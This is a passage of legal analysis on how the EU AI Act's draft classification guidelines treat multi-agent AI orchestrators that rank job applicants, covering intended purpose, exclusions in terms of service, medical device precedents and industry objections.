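On the narrow reading, this system isn't high-risk merely because the orchestrator assembled a hiring chain. Counting the subagents separately wouldn't change the result, because the vendor didn't intend the ranking subagent to rank candidates either. On the broad reading, the orchestrator's configuration is enough to make the whole product high-risk, including the parts that extract data and draft letters.

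### A ranking agent from another company

Now suppose the orchestrator sends the extracted table to an agent that a recruitment-software company sells for ranking candidates. The ranking agent is high-risk on both readings, because its provider intends it for that use. The readings differ on whether the orchestrator and the extraction subagent are also high-risk.

On the narrow reading, the orchestrator and its extraction subagent stay outside the high-risk class if nobody had arranged the combination in advance. This could change if the vendor had advertised the ranking agent as a built-in connection for recruitment. On the broad reading, the two companies' products form one high-risk system, which includes the extraction subagent because it feeds the ranking.

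A practical argument for assessing the whole chain is that it could reveal errors neither company would find by testing its own product alone. The recruitment-software company may have tested its agent thoroughly on complete CVs, but not on this table. If the extraction subagent omitted foreign degrees, the ranking agent could place the affected candidates too low while working exactly as tested.

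However, neither company may have known about the combination before Monday, and paragraph 75 doesn't identify a provider for it. DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as largely placing the burden on the entity that determines and directs a high-risk use. The firm that wants the analyst is an obvious candidate, but its manager chose neither the ranking agent nor the ranking task. Article 25 governs whether the firm would become the provider.

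If the outside agent were also a general-purpose product, the narrow reading could leave the whole chain outside the high-risk class, even though the candidates would receive the same ranking.

### Objections to the single-system rule

Most of the published criticism comes from industry. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (2026), in its statement on the draft, calls "material influence" vague and says that businesses will struggle to determine system boundaries and divide responsibility. It notes that companies now combine agents from different vendors with open-source components and rule-based tools. This objection applies directly to the outside ranking agent. Airia, a vendor, also asks for more worked examples of the threshold for agentic systems in its blog post *EU AI Act Part 6*.

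The Chamber also worries that if a combined system profiles people, each AI system within it may become high-risk. Paragraph 75 produces one high-risk system, and presumably one conformity assessment, so it doesn't quite have this effect. Paragraph 90 is more troubling because the Commission classes the component itself as high-risk. The difference could be considerable for a small company that supplies only a document reader.

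The Chamber also objects that many agents merely transfer information, handle documents or coordinate work while people make the final decisions. It argues that interaction between components shouldn't by itself create a presumption of high-risk status. This is a fair criticism of paragraph 90 read literally, but a weaker one of paragraph 75, which requires more than interaction. An Annex III use also remains an Annex III use when a person makes the final decision. The Chamber proposes letting companies rely on their own assessment if they honestly document their components and how they interact, with penalties only for deliberate misrepresentation.

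In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA, a trade association for business-software companies, asks the Commission to revise paragraph 90 along with paragraphs 11 and 12, which concern how providers describe their systems. BSA argues that together the three paragraphs "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. Paragraph 90 can't do that alone, because it only removes an exemption, but it would leave vendors with less protection once a broad product description covers an Annex III use.

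ACT, an association of small technology companies, wants more certainty about routine components. Its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) asks the Commission to list routing, formatting and scheduling as narrow procedural tasks when they don't determine an Annex III outcome, and to count data organisation and retrieval as preparatory. ACT would give responsibility for the exemption assessment to whoever defines the intended purpose and controls the relevant risk. That works for a fixed chain, but in the analyst example the orchestrator defined the subagents' tasks, and software can't take legal responsibility for an assessment.

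According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-society group, argues that a system that materially influences decisions should remain high-risk even if it appears to meet one of the exemption's conditions. The group also warns that people may rely too heavily on AI outputs even when they formally make the final decision. On this approach, an extraction system intended for recruitment could be high-risk on its own if its table substantially affected the shortlist, so it would matter less whether the chain counted as one system or three.

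## Whose intended purpose decides the classification?

A chain of agents that ranks job applicants is high-risk under Article 6(2) only if its intended purpose includes hiring, and Article 3(12) defines that purpose as the use the provider intends. In the analyst example, one company trained the language model, another may have built the orchestrator around it, and a third may have sold the agent that did the ranking. The firm wanted to hire an analyst, and the orchestrator wrote the only text that mentions ranking.

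### The wording of Article 3(12)

The Act defines an AI system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". Under this definition, only a system has an intended purpose, not a language model or a single task. The orchestrator has one intended purpose, which may include many uses, and that purpose doesn't change when the orchestrator switches from booking a meeting room to ranking candidates.

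The words "by the provider" limit the definition to the provider's intentions. If a customer buys a product to sort CVs, that plan does not count under the definition, even if the vendor suspects it.

The use includes "the specific context and conditions of use". Summarising CVs in a recruitment department is a different use from summarising them in a university course on job applications. The conditions might include the kind of data the system may process or a requirement that a person check its output.

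Finally, the provider must have specified the use in its instructions, its promotional or sales materials and statements, or its technical documentation. An intention that appears in none of these therefore counts for little. If the vendor's sales director hoped to win over recruitment agencies and said so in an internal email, the email might help an authority interpret a vague brochure, but it is not one of the listed sources. "Statements" is the broadest term, and it arguably covers an employee telling a customer during a demonstration that the product is good at screening CVs.

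Technical documentation is on the list, but the Act requires it only for high-risk systems, so a vendor that has already decided its orchestrator isn't high-risk may never write any. The vendor's website and instructions then matter more.

In paragraph 11 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to leave "no ambiguity" about the intended use. They should describe the system's functionalities and, if they intend it for several contexts, each of those contexts. A company that makes CV-ranking software can do this in a page. The vendor of a general-purpose orchestrator would have to list hundreds of contexts or write something like "office work", which covers both hiring and travel bookings.

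### The companies behind the agents

The company that trained the language model doesn't set the orchestrator's purpose. It may have published a guide that shows the model screening CVs, but the guide describes the model, and somebody else provides the system. Looking further down the supply chain also makes practical sense. Gardhouse and colleagues note that model providers generally have more technical expertise and resources than the companies that build on their models, but cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only inside a particular agent with particular tools. If one company makes both the model and the orchestrator, only its statements about the orchestrator matter under Article 6(2). A brochure that used one brand name for both would presumably count.

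The orchestrator's vendor is the natural candidate because it developed the system, sold it under its own name and wrote the documents that Article 3(12) lists.

The subagents in the original example have no provider of their own. The orchestrator configured the ranking subagent from the vendor's software, and nobody developed or marketed it separately. An agent from another company, such as the recruitment-software company's ranking agent, has the intended purpose that its own provider specified. If that provider sells the agent for "data analysis", its purpose remains data analysis even when it receives a table of candidates and an instruction to rank them. Whether data analysis includes ranking people then depends on the provider's documents.

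### The firm that uses the system

The firm's purpose does not count under Article 3(12) as long as the firm is only a deployer. This is so even though the firm had the clearest purpose in the everyday sense, since it wanted an analyst and stood to benefit from the shortlist. A written company policy that allowed staff to use the orchestrator for shortlisting would not change this, because it would not be information supplied by the provider.

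If the firm built the orchestrator for its own staff, it is also the provider, and its internal instructions would help to define the intended purpose. The same staff policy could therefore make the system high-risk in one firm and have no effect on classification in another, depending on who built the software.

A deployer can also become the provider of a system it bought. According to the European Commission's summary, Article 25(1)(c) applies when a deployer or other third party modifies the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. The deployer's purpose would then matter because the law would treat the deployer as the provider.

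### Why the orchestrator has no intended purpose

Software wrote the instruction to rank candidates, which is the most specific statement of purpose in the example. But Article 3(3) defines a provider as a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body. Software is none of these, so it cannot be the provider whose intention Article 3(12) describes.

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as one that generates outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives", and Recital 12 adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. The orchestrator's objective on Monday was to fill the post, and the ranking subagent's was to put the candidates in order, but neither objective is an intended purpose.

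This distinction fits the rest of the Act. Whoever sets the purpose of a high-risk system must test, document and register it, and answer to an authority. If an orchestrator could set the purpose, nobody would owe those duties.

The instructions an orchestrator writes are hard to count as the vendor's own statements, even though the vendor built it to write them. Article 3(12) concerns information that the provider supplies about the use of its system. A prompt that one agent sends to another gives no information to customers or authorities, and in this case it was written long after the sale. The vendor's advertising is a better basis for attributing the task to the vendor. A vendor that sells a product on the promise that it will work out the necessary steps by itself has arguably intended the ordinary steps of ordinary office jobs, which include ranking candidates for a post.

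Messages to the user are harder to classify. Suppose the orchestrator had shown the manager the message "Shall I rank the candidates?" The question would be promotional material or an instruction for use if the vendor's designers had put it on the start screen as a suggested task. But if the language model generated it for this manager alone, no person at the vendor made the suggestion. An authority that found thousands of such messages could still ask why the vendor had not noticed them.

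### System prompts and templates

A provider's own prompts differ from those its orchestrator writes because a person at the company chose the words before the sale. They include the system prompt, a standing text the model receives before any user's request, and subagent templates, which are ready-made roles that the orchestrator can fill in and start.

Many such texts have no bearing on Annex III. Anthropic's guidance to its research orchestrator, for example, was about how many subagents to create for questions of different complexity. But a vendor might write a template called "Candidate ranker", or tell the orchestrator to create a ranking subagent whenever a mailbox contains job applications.

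In paragraph 12, which concerns broadly described systems, the European Commission adds contractual arrangements, terms of service and usage policies to the materials named in Article 3(12). It does not mention system prompts or templates, so they have to fit one of the existing categories. A template that customers can see in a menu fits easily because it shows them what the product does, as instructions or a sales brochure would. It is also one of the functionalities that paragraph 11 requires the provider to describe.

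A hidden prompt is less straightforward because the vendor has not supplied it to customers. An accurate technical description of the system would still include it, since it determines what the system does when applications arrive. A vendor that left the prompt out should not be better off than a competitor that documented the same prompt. A market surveillance authority could reasonably treat the prompt as part of the documentation the vendor should have written, although the definition does not expressly allow this.

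The table applies this reasoning to five texts that might exist in the analyst example.

| Text | Written by | Written | Does it help to define the intended purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website that offers help with "any office task" | The vendor | Before the sale | Yes, but its scope is debatable |
| A menu template called "Candidate ranker" | The vendor | Before the sale | Almost certainly |
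| A hidden prompt to rank applicants when applications arrive | The vendor | Before the sale | Probably |
| "Fill the analyst post by Friday" | The manager | After the sale | No |
| "Put the candidates in order of fit for the post" | The orchestrator | After the sale | No |

### When the provider has to decide

Most of the uses in Annex III begin with "intended to be used". In paragraph 77, the European Commission equates this phrase with the intended purpose "as defined by the provider". If the intended purpose does not include an Annex III use, the system "cannot be classified as high-risk" under Article 6(2).

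Under paragraph 78, the provider must assess the intended use before it places the system on the EU market or puts it into service, and a high-risk system has to meet the requirements at that moment. Whether anybody ever uses the system that way doesn't matter, so a vendor that advertises candidate ranking has a high-risk system even if every customer uses it only for booking travel. By the same logic, if hiring was not part of the intended purpose when the vendor made its assessment, the manager's request months later does not make that assessment wrong.

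The vendor can at least apply this rule by checking which uses its own website, instructions for use and templates include, even though it could not predict every instruction its orchestrator might write.

The rule suits a product with a launch date better than an online service that keeps changing. An orchestrator's vendor may add a template, replace the language model and, months later, publish a success story about a recruitment agency. That story is promotional material, so it bears on the intended purpose, but it appeared after the assessment. The two paragraphs do not address this case. The sensible reading is that a provider must reassess its system when it changes its own statements about the system. Otherwise, it could launch a product for "office work" and start selling it for hiring a month later. Article 25(1)(c) would not prevent this, because it concerns third parties that change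 a system's purpose.

Older products may be exempt anyway. According to Legal 500, Annex III systems placed on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. A new ranking template might count as a design change, but it is not obvious that a new success story on the website would.

### The provider's statements

Under the most literal interpretation, the provider's statements decide the classification. The European Commission takes this position in paragraph 77, and it follows from the wording of Article 3(12). This interpretation lets providers learn their obligations before they sell anything, and it prevents a customer from imposing a conformity assessment on a provider by typing one sentence.

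The weakness of the intended-purpose test is that the regulated company writes the texts that decide the classification. A vendor could call its product a "productivity assistant" while knowing that recruiters were among its best customers. The Commission addresses this mainly through paragraph 12, which treats a broad description as covering high-risk uses unless it consistently excludes them. DLA Piper describes the effect as a presumption that broadly marketed multi-purpose systems have high-risk purposes.

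Under that presumption, the classification still depends on the vendor's texts, but omissions count against the vendor. This departs from the wording of Article 3(12), which refers to a use "as specified" by the provider. A vendor that never mentions hiring could argue that it has not specified that use. The Commission could reply that "any office task" does specify hiring, because hiring is an office task. That reply is convincing against a vendor that promises to do everything, but less so against one that says little about its product's purpose.

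### Evidence of actual use

Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid high-risk status by stating a purpose outside Annex III, or whether authorities may look beyond that statement to how people deploy and use an agent. They cite a 2025 German article by Rolf Schwartmann and Kai Zenner on applications of general-purpose AI. They then summarise paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, which they say provide "much-needed clarity".

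That paragraph clarifies how to read a provider's materials but leaves the question about actual use partly open. In it, the European Commission refers to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's functionalities and capabilities, so an authority could apply the test to a product that nobody has bought yet.

Actual use could matter as evidence of what the provider intended. Suppose an authority finds that a fifth of the vendor's customers use the orchestrator to sort job applications, and that the vendor's support staff help them set it up. These facts show what the vendor meant by "office work", and the support messages may themselves be statements under Article 3(12). The European Commission says in paragraph 13 that market surveillance authorities supervise the provider's assessment. That supervision would mean little if they had to accept the provider's description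 without checking other evidence.

Letting actual use replace the provider's intention goes further. Suppose the same number of customers sort applications without the vendor's knowledge and against clear and consistent terms. The authority could classify the product as high-risk only by treating the customers' purpose as the vendor's. Paragraph 77 and the phrase "by the provider" both appear to rule this out.

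The strongest argument for this larger step is that candidates need the same protection however the provider marketed the product. Gardhouse and colleagues worry about this gap in protection. However, a rule based on usage would make a product's classification depend on facts that the provider learns only after the compliance deadline. It would also be hard to decide how many customers or candidates were enough to change the classification.

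### When a user starts a hiring task

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a safety test for AI agents in simulated offices, reaches a stricter result for vendors. Its policy section considers an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to prioritise or filter job applications. According to the paper, "someone must be a high-risk AI provider" in such a case, and someone must be a deployer.

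Bisconti and colleagues start from Article 6(2), under which the provider is whoever marketed the system, or put it into service, with an intended purpose that includes an Annex III use. They infer from paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines that a product marketed as a general-purpose agent seems to be intended for every use that its documents do not explicitly and consistently forbid. They accept that the employee probably started the high-risk use. But because, in the draft's words, "human involvement cannot change the purpose", they conclude that the obligations in Articles 9 to 17, which range from risk management to quality management, fall on the agent's provider. They also acknowledge that the guidelines are a draft and not binding.

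The sentence about human involvement does not support the claim they cite it for. It comes from paragraph 70, where the European Commission explains why a system remains high-risk even when a person supervises it. Arthur Cox reads the passage the same way, summarising it under the heading "Human involvement does not remove high-risk status". The recruiter who checks a ranking is involved in this sense, but an employee who decides to use a general assistant for hiring is not.

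Article 25(1)(c) also shows that people can change a system's intended purpose. It applies to a deployer that modifies the purpose of a system that was not high-risk before. If no user could do this, the provision would never apply.

Bisconti and colleagues' conclusion can still be right for many products. If the vendor's documents promise help with everything and exclude nothing, they already include hiring, so the system was high-risk at launch. The employee's request therefore does not change its classification, and Article 25(1)(c) does not apply. The inference from paragraph 12 is enough for this result, without the sentence about human involvement.

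If the vendor has clearly and consistently excluded hiring, however, the inference from paragraph 12 fails, and the argument offers no replacement. The firm may have become the provider by changing the purpose. Or the manager's one request may not amount to a change of purpose, in which case there may be no provider of a high-risk system at all. Bisconti and colleagues say that someone must be the provider, but they don't explain why. A gap in the law would be unwelcome, but the law could still have one.

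*Boiling the Frog* is also less clear than it should be about the model provider's position. Its policy section distinguishes a general-purpose model from a high-risk system, but later suggests that the draft could bring general-purpose models into the high-risk category. Article 6 classifies systems, so this could happen only indirectly, through the products that contain the models.

The argument is somewhat stronger for an orchestrator than for the agent in the paper. The employee in the paper explicitly asked for the applications to be filtered, and so plausibly gave the product a new purpose. The manager in the analyst example asked only for the post to be filled. If the vendor's product selected the ranking task, it is harder to argue that the firm modified the system's purpose, and more natural to ask what the vendor intended the product to do with such a request.

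### The closest precedent: medical devices

The Court of Justice has had little occasion to interpret Article 3(12) because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. It has considered the same problem in medical device law, where the manufacturer's intended purpose also helps determine which products the law covers. The comparison is natural because, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, the AI Act's conformity assessment system follows existing EU product-safety legislation.

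*Brain Products* (C-219/11, 2012) concerned ActiveTwo, a device that recorded electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. According to Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012), the device's Dutch manufacturer, BioSemi, had not designed it for diagnosis or treatment, and researchers used it to study cognition. The Court held that a product that otherwise fits the definition of a medical device is outside the directive then in force if its manufacturer does not intend it for a medical purpose.

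This supports the view that the provider's statements govern. On that view, an orchestrator would not be a hiring system merely because it can rank CVs. But BioSemi intended ActiveTwo specifically for research, whereas the vendor of a general-purpose orchestrator may have stated no particular purpose, or included every purpose. *Brain Products* therefore helps a vendor much more if it has said its product is for travel and expenses than if it has said the product is for anything.

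The Advocate General, who advises the Court but does not bind it, had suggested a limit. William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices* reports his view that a product whose nature is solely medical must count as a medical device even if its manufacturer doesn't describe it as one. He did not want to classify products by objective factors alone, since research equipment could then not be sold. Applied to AI, this limit would cover an agent labelled a "productivity tool" that could only rank candidates, but not an orchestrator that also books rooms and formats slides.

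In **Snitem** (C-329/16, 2017), Snitem, a French trade association for medical technology, and Philips France challenged the rules for a program that helped hospital doctors to prescribe. The program compared a patient's data with the medicine the doctor had in mind and warned of contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) sets out the directive's definition, which included software "intended by its manufacturer to be used specifically for diagnostic and/or therapeutic purposes".

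The Court held that such a program is a medical device, even though it does not act directly in or on the human body. Taylor Wessing (2018) explains that the Court considered both the software's objective and the action resulting from it. As Mondaq also reports, the Court relied on *Brain Products* in finding that use in a medical context is not enough and that the manufacturer must have intended a specifically medical purpose. Similarly, an orchestrator does not become high-risk because a personnel department uses it to order chairs.

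*Snitem* is also relevant to products with many functions, because only the functionality that checked the patient's data counted as a medical device, according to MedTech Intelligence. A vendor might argue by analogy that only the ranking function of its orchestrator can be high-risk. The meeting-room bookings would then not be high-risk, but this conflicts with the Commission's approach in paragraph 75, which treats a combined system as a whole. The analogy also assumes that the manufacturer can identify the regulated function before the sale. Philips knew that its program checked doses, but the orchestrator's vendor had no separate ranking function to identify before the sale, because the orchestrator only assembled one on Monday.

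In *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), decided in 2026, the Court held that a manufacturer's promotional statements alone do not make a product a medical device. The product must also objectively perform a medical function or be capable of doing so. The case concerned blank patient wristbands for hospitals, which the Court held were not medical devices. Bird & Bird's *Is your healthcare AI tool a medical device* describes the manufacturer's argument that the wristbands helped staff identify patients and so reduced medication errors. Sidley expects the judgment to help classify borderline software and AI tools.

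The law firms describe the test slightly differently. Heuking (2026) refers to the manufacturer's information and the product's objective capability, while Osborne Clarke calls the manufacturer's wording one element of the definition but not the only one. In Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device*, the manufacturer's purpose is "based on data regarding the product's actual use". This version would give some support to authorities that want to look at how customers use an agent, but even on this version, the Court added function to the manufacturer's intention rather than replacing it.

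In *Diagramm Halbach*, a product fell outside the regulated class, despite its manufacturer's medical claims, because it did not meet the requirement of an objective function. An orchestrator, by contrast, may be able to do far more than its vendor claims. It can rank CVs or score a borrower whether or not the vendor mentions either task. It would therefore pass the functional test for most of the office work in Annex III, and its classification would again depend on the vendor's wording.

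## Can a provider exclude high-risk uses by saying so?

If a provider's own wording decides whether its orchestrator is high-risk, the provider could try to avoid that classification by forbidding customers in its terms of service to use the product for hiring, credit scoring or anything else in Annex III. In paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission accepts such an exclusion only if the provider's manual, website, examples and contracts are all consistent with it.

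### The test in paragraph 12

Paragraph 12 applies to systems with multiple purposes and to general-purpose AI systems. The European Commission first checks whether the provider presents the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions". If the provider does so and does not consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the whole system high-risk. This applies "in particular" where the high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

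A provider can therefore avoid high-risk status in two ways. It can sell a narrower product, such as an orchestrator for travel and expenses, which hardly needs a list of forbidden uses. Or it can keep the broad product and exclude the high-risk uses. In both cases it must describe the limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials.

Under the Commission's wording, merely excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning "effectively provides for or promotes such uses". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises this a little more strictly, saying that a system may still be high-risk if the marketing implies or encourages high-risk uses. The difference could matter to a vendor whose website promises help with "every job in the office". That slogan implies hiring but doesn't exactly promote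 it, so a clear exclusion elsewhere might be enough under the Commission's wording but not under Addleshaw Goddard's.

The exclusion also has to be complete, because one high-risk use is enough to make a system high-risk. Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, credit, education, migration and the administration of justice. A vendor that rules out hiring and credit scoring but not exam marking would still have a high-risk orchestrator if a school could use it to mark exams.

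The vendor could try to solve this by excluding "all uses listed in Annex III", which covers every listed use but isn't very concrete. The manager who wants an analyst has probably never read Annex III and would not learn from this clause that ranking applicants is on the list. It would be safer to name the main uses in ordinary words and refer to the Annex for the rest.

It is less clear how many documents have to be broadly worded before the test applies. The European Commission joins the instructions, contracts, policies, sales materials and technical documentation with "or", so one broadly worded brochure might be enough even if the manual is narrowly worded. A provider that wants to rely on an exclusion would have to check everything it publishes, including old blog posts.

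### The same orchestrator with different documents

The table applies paragraph 12 to five vendors that sell the same orchestrator but describe it differently. In every case, the software could rank job applicants.

| What the vendor publishes | Probable result under paragraph 12 |
|---|---|
| The website offers help with "any office task", and no document mentions hiring | High-risk |
| The terms forbid hiring, but the website features a recruitment agency that shortlists candidates with the product | High-risk |
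| Every document allows hiring if a person reviews the results | High-risk |
| The website, manual and terms all exclude Annex III uses and name the main ones, and no example contradicts them | Not high-risk |
| Every document describes a product for travel and expenses only | Not high-risk |

In the second case, the vendor plainly contradicts itself by forbidding shortlisting in one place and advertising it in another. Smaller inconsistencies will be harder to judge, such as a salesperson showing the product sorting CVs at a trade fair, or a support page explaining how to connect it to a recruitment database. One such page among thousands seems a weak reason to make the whole product high-risk, but the Commission's demand for coherence "across all materials" contains no allowance for minor slips.

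Statements by other people should matter less than the provider's own. If a customer posts a video of the orchestrator ranking candidates, the video isn't part of the provider's presentation unless the provider shares it. A reseller's brochure is harder to classify, especially if the provider supplied the text.

The fourth vendor's case is harder because its documents are consistent, but the orchestrator still ranks candidates whenever a manager asks it to fill a post. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) concludes from the draft that a provider won't be protected if its description of a system doesn't match what the system does in practice. That goes further than paragraph 12, where the Commission lists documents, examples and positioning but not the system's behaviour. An authority could still argue that a product that ranks candidates on request "effectively provides for" that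 use. The vendor would have a stronger defence if it had also made the orchestrator refuse such requests, although the Commission does not expressly require technical blocking.

### Exclusion and permission with human review

Large AI companies often use a different kind of clause, which allows sensitive uses as long as a person is involved. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in areas that include employment and credit. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 forbids automated decisions that harm people's rights in areas such as employment and finance without human supervision. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 lists CV screening, hiring tools and decisions about creditworthiness as high-risk use cases, and requires review by a qualified professional when the product serves consumers.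 Companies revise these policies often, so a provider has to assess its system against the version in force at the time.

These clauses exclude only hiring without supervision, so they still permit supervised hiring. A vendor that allows customers to rank candidates if a person checks the list has described a hiring use and a condition of use, which Article 3(12) counts as part of the intended purpose.

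The review also does not take the system out of the high-risk class. Under a clause requiring it, customers must do part of what the Act would require for a high-risk system, but the vendor may not have done its own part, such as testing the ranking or documenting its accuracy. In the analyst example, the firm could comply fully with such a clause by having the manager check the shortlist, and the vendor would have permitted exactly what the ranking subagent did.

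A vendor could argue that permitting a use is different from intending it, just as a maker of kitchen knives permits customers to open parcels with them but doesn't intend the knives for that. This argument is reasonable under Article 3(12) alone. It is weaker under paragraph 12, because a broadly marketed system needs a limit or an exclusion, and a clause that permits hiring on conditions is neither. A vendor whose policy names CV screening would also find it hard to claim that it never considered the use.

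These clauses may make more sense as rules for language models than as descriptions of finished products. A company that licenses its model to developers has good reason to permit use in hiring, since one of them may be building a recruitment tool and intend to comply with the Act as its provider. The same company may sell an office orchestrator that it doesn't want to be high-risk. If it applies one usage policy to both, the permission meant for developers also becomes part of its description of the orchestrator. To satisfy paragraph 12, it would need a separate policy for the orchestrator with a real exclusion.

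DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly promote it for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decision-making. It concludes that these providers may be unable to avoid high-risk status by adding an exception to their terms. They would also have to stop advertising for those uses, which might lose them some of their best customers.

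### The rule the Council proposed in 2022

The idea that a provider must exclude high-risk uses or accept some high-risk duties predates the draft guidelines. The Commission's original proposal for the Act, in April 2021, had no separate regime for general-purpose systems. The Council of the European Union, which represents member state governments, added one in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The new Title IA covered AI systems that can serve many different purposes, including systems that other companies might build into high-risk products. The Council adopted this text as its negotiating position on 6 December 2022 (Pingen, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023).

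Article 4b of that text would also have applied certain requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that might be used as high-risk systems or as parts of them. These requirements would have applied only after the Commission adopted an implementing act, a detailed rule made under the main law, specifying how they should work for general-purpose systems. Before adopting it, the Commission would have had to consult, assess the impact in detail, and consider technical feasibility, the market and how companies supply these systems to one another. The member states would have kept the final say.

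Article 4c would have exempted a provider from these duties if the provider explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or other information accompanying the system. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that discovered or was told of misuse on the market had to take proportionate measures to prevent more of it.

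This rule would have required the vendor in the analyst post example to do more than keep its brochures consistent. Suppose the vendor's manual had excluded hiring, but the vendor knew from support requests that dozens of customers used the orchestrator to sort CVs. The exclusion might have failed because the vendor had reason to expect this misuse, and the vendor would have had to address the misuse either way.

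The European Parliament preferred to regulate the underlying models. A later paper by the Council of the European Union contrasts its own Article 4b, on general-purpose systems, with Parliament's Article 28b, on "foundation models", large models on which developers build many different products. The final Act is closer to Parliament's approach. It has a chapter of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models but no equivalent of Title IA for the systems built on them.

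### What the final Act kept

Some of the Council's approach remains in Recital 85, which says that general-purpose AI systems may be used "as high-risk AI systems by themselves" or as components of other high-risk systems. It says their providers should cooperate closely with the providers of those high-risk systems, and with the authorities, so that the high-risk systems can comply.

Both sides can use recital 85. The words "by themselves" support the Commission, because they show that the legislators accepted that general-purpose systems could be high-risk. But the recital also refers to use by "other providers", which suggests that the company responsible for the high-risk system will often not be the general-purpose vendor. On that reading, the vendor would mainly have to cooperate. A recital helps to interpret the Act but cannot impose a duty by itself, so neither side can win on recital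 85 alone.

An express exclusion also remains in Article 25(2), where it limits what an original provider owes to a company that later turns the system into a high-risk one. The legislators therefore knew how to give an exclusion legal effect, but they did not write a general rule that a provider who fails to exclude high-risk uses has a high-risk system.

### Whether paragraph 12 revives the dropped rule

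Paragraph 12 is structured like the Council's text. In both, a general-purpose system is subject to high-risk duties by default, the provider can avoid them by excluding high-risk uses, and a merely formal exclusion doesn't count. They differ mainly in what triggers the default, how heavy the duties are, and what happens when customers ignore the exclusion.

The Commission's draft is milder than the Council's default in one respect, because paragraph 12 depends on how the provider presents the system rather than on what it might be used for. A powerful orchestrator sold only for travel bookings would therefore avoid high-risk classification without the provider having to exclude high-risk uses. But the draft's consequences are harsher, because a provider whose system is covered would owe all the high-risk duties, rather than a selection that the Commission had first adapted to general-purpose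 systems.

The two texts also set different tests for an exclusion. The Council's would have considered the provider's good faith and its reasons to expect misuse, while the Commission's considers whether the exclusion is consistent with the provider's other materials. A provider with consistent documents could pass the Commission's test while knowing that customers ignored them, and paragraph 12 does not require it to act on that knowledge.

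Paragraph 12 resembles a rule that the legislators dropped, though it does not fully restore it, and the resemblance gives critics a reasonable argument. If the legislators considered default duties for general-purpose systems and left them out, non-binding guidelines are an odd place to introduce similar duties. The Commission can answer that it is only interpreting "intended purpose", and the Court of Justice might agree in the case of a vendor with very broad advertising. But the legislative history makes it harder to treat a vendor's silence alone as an intention to sell a hiring tool.

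### Disclaimers in medical device law

The medical device cases support a similar view. In *Brain Products*, the device stayed outside the medical rules because its manufacturer chose to sell it only for research. The Advocate General would have disregarded such a choice only for a product that was solely medical by nature. An exclusion makes sense for a general-purpose orchestrator, because customers can respect it and still have a useful product.

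However, the medical device rules applied only to products with a specifically medical purpose, so a manufacturer of general equipment didn't have to list the treatments it wasn't intended for. Under paragraph 12, by contrast, a general-purpose system is high-risk if its vendor says nothing about hiring. The Commission could defend the difference by pointing out that few makers of general equipment promise it will do any task a hospital might have, whereas vendors of AI agents routinely make such promises.

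### The objection from industry

Business groups argued in the 2026 consultation that paragraph 12 would make almost every general-purpose product high-risk. Borak (2026) reported this concern in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* when the consultation closed. The software association BSA argues in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that a general-purpose system can by nature serve many purposes and that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. BSA concludes that the draft turns the intended-purpose test into a "capability test".

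BSA overstates what the Commission asks for. It says that a system is high-risk unless the provider "consistently prevents every such use", but the Commission wrote about limiting the application or excluding the uses, and about describing those limits. A provider can describe a limit even if a determined customer could get around it. A test based only on capability would also make the travel orchestrator high-risk, because it runs on a model that could rank candidates, but paragraph 12 doesn't classify it as high-risk.

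The objection is stronger for a vendor that has advertised broadly without publishing any exclusion. A capable orchestrator can perform nearly every Annex III use that consists of office work, and most of these uses are foreseeable. For such a vendor, the product's capabilities come close to determining what the law treats as its purpose. Only vendors that had carefully excluded all eight Annex III areas could still offer general-purpose systems that are not high-risk.

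BSA asks the Commission to delete the sentence about uses that are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable", but this might achieve less than it hopes. BSA would also need the preceding sentence changed, because that sentence contains the rule that a broad presentation without limits includes high-risk uses. The phrase "in particular" only introduces the clearest case. Deleting only the second sentence might even deprive vendors of an argument, because they could no longer cite it when a high-risk use was technically possible but remote.

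In its earlier response to the consultation, BSA proposed that a system should not count as high-risk if it is presented as general-purpose and clearly presented as not specifically designed for particular high-risk uses. This standard is much easier to satisfy than paragraph 12. The orchestrator's vendor could write "not specifically designed for recruitment" on its website and still sell to recruiters, because that wording doesn't rule out using the product for recruitment. BSA has also asked, more modestly, for examples of contracts and documents that limit high-risk uses consistently enough. These would be useful whichever standard the Commission adopts.

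BSA also argues that a provider does not meet the high-risk criteria when it puts a general-purpose system on the market, because somebody else chooses the high-risk use later. In BSA's view, the company that makes that choice should be the provider of the resulting high-risk system. This argument fits a firm that deliberately turns a general assistant into a recruitment tool, but it fits the analyst post less well because nobody at the firm chose the high-risk use.

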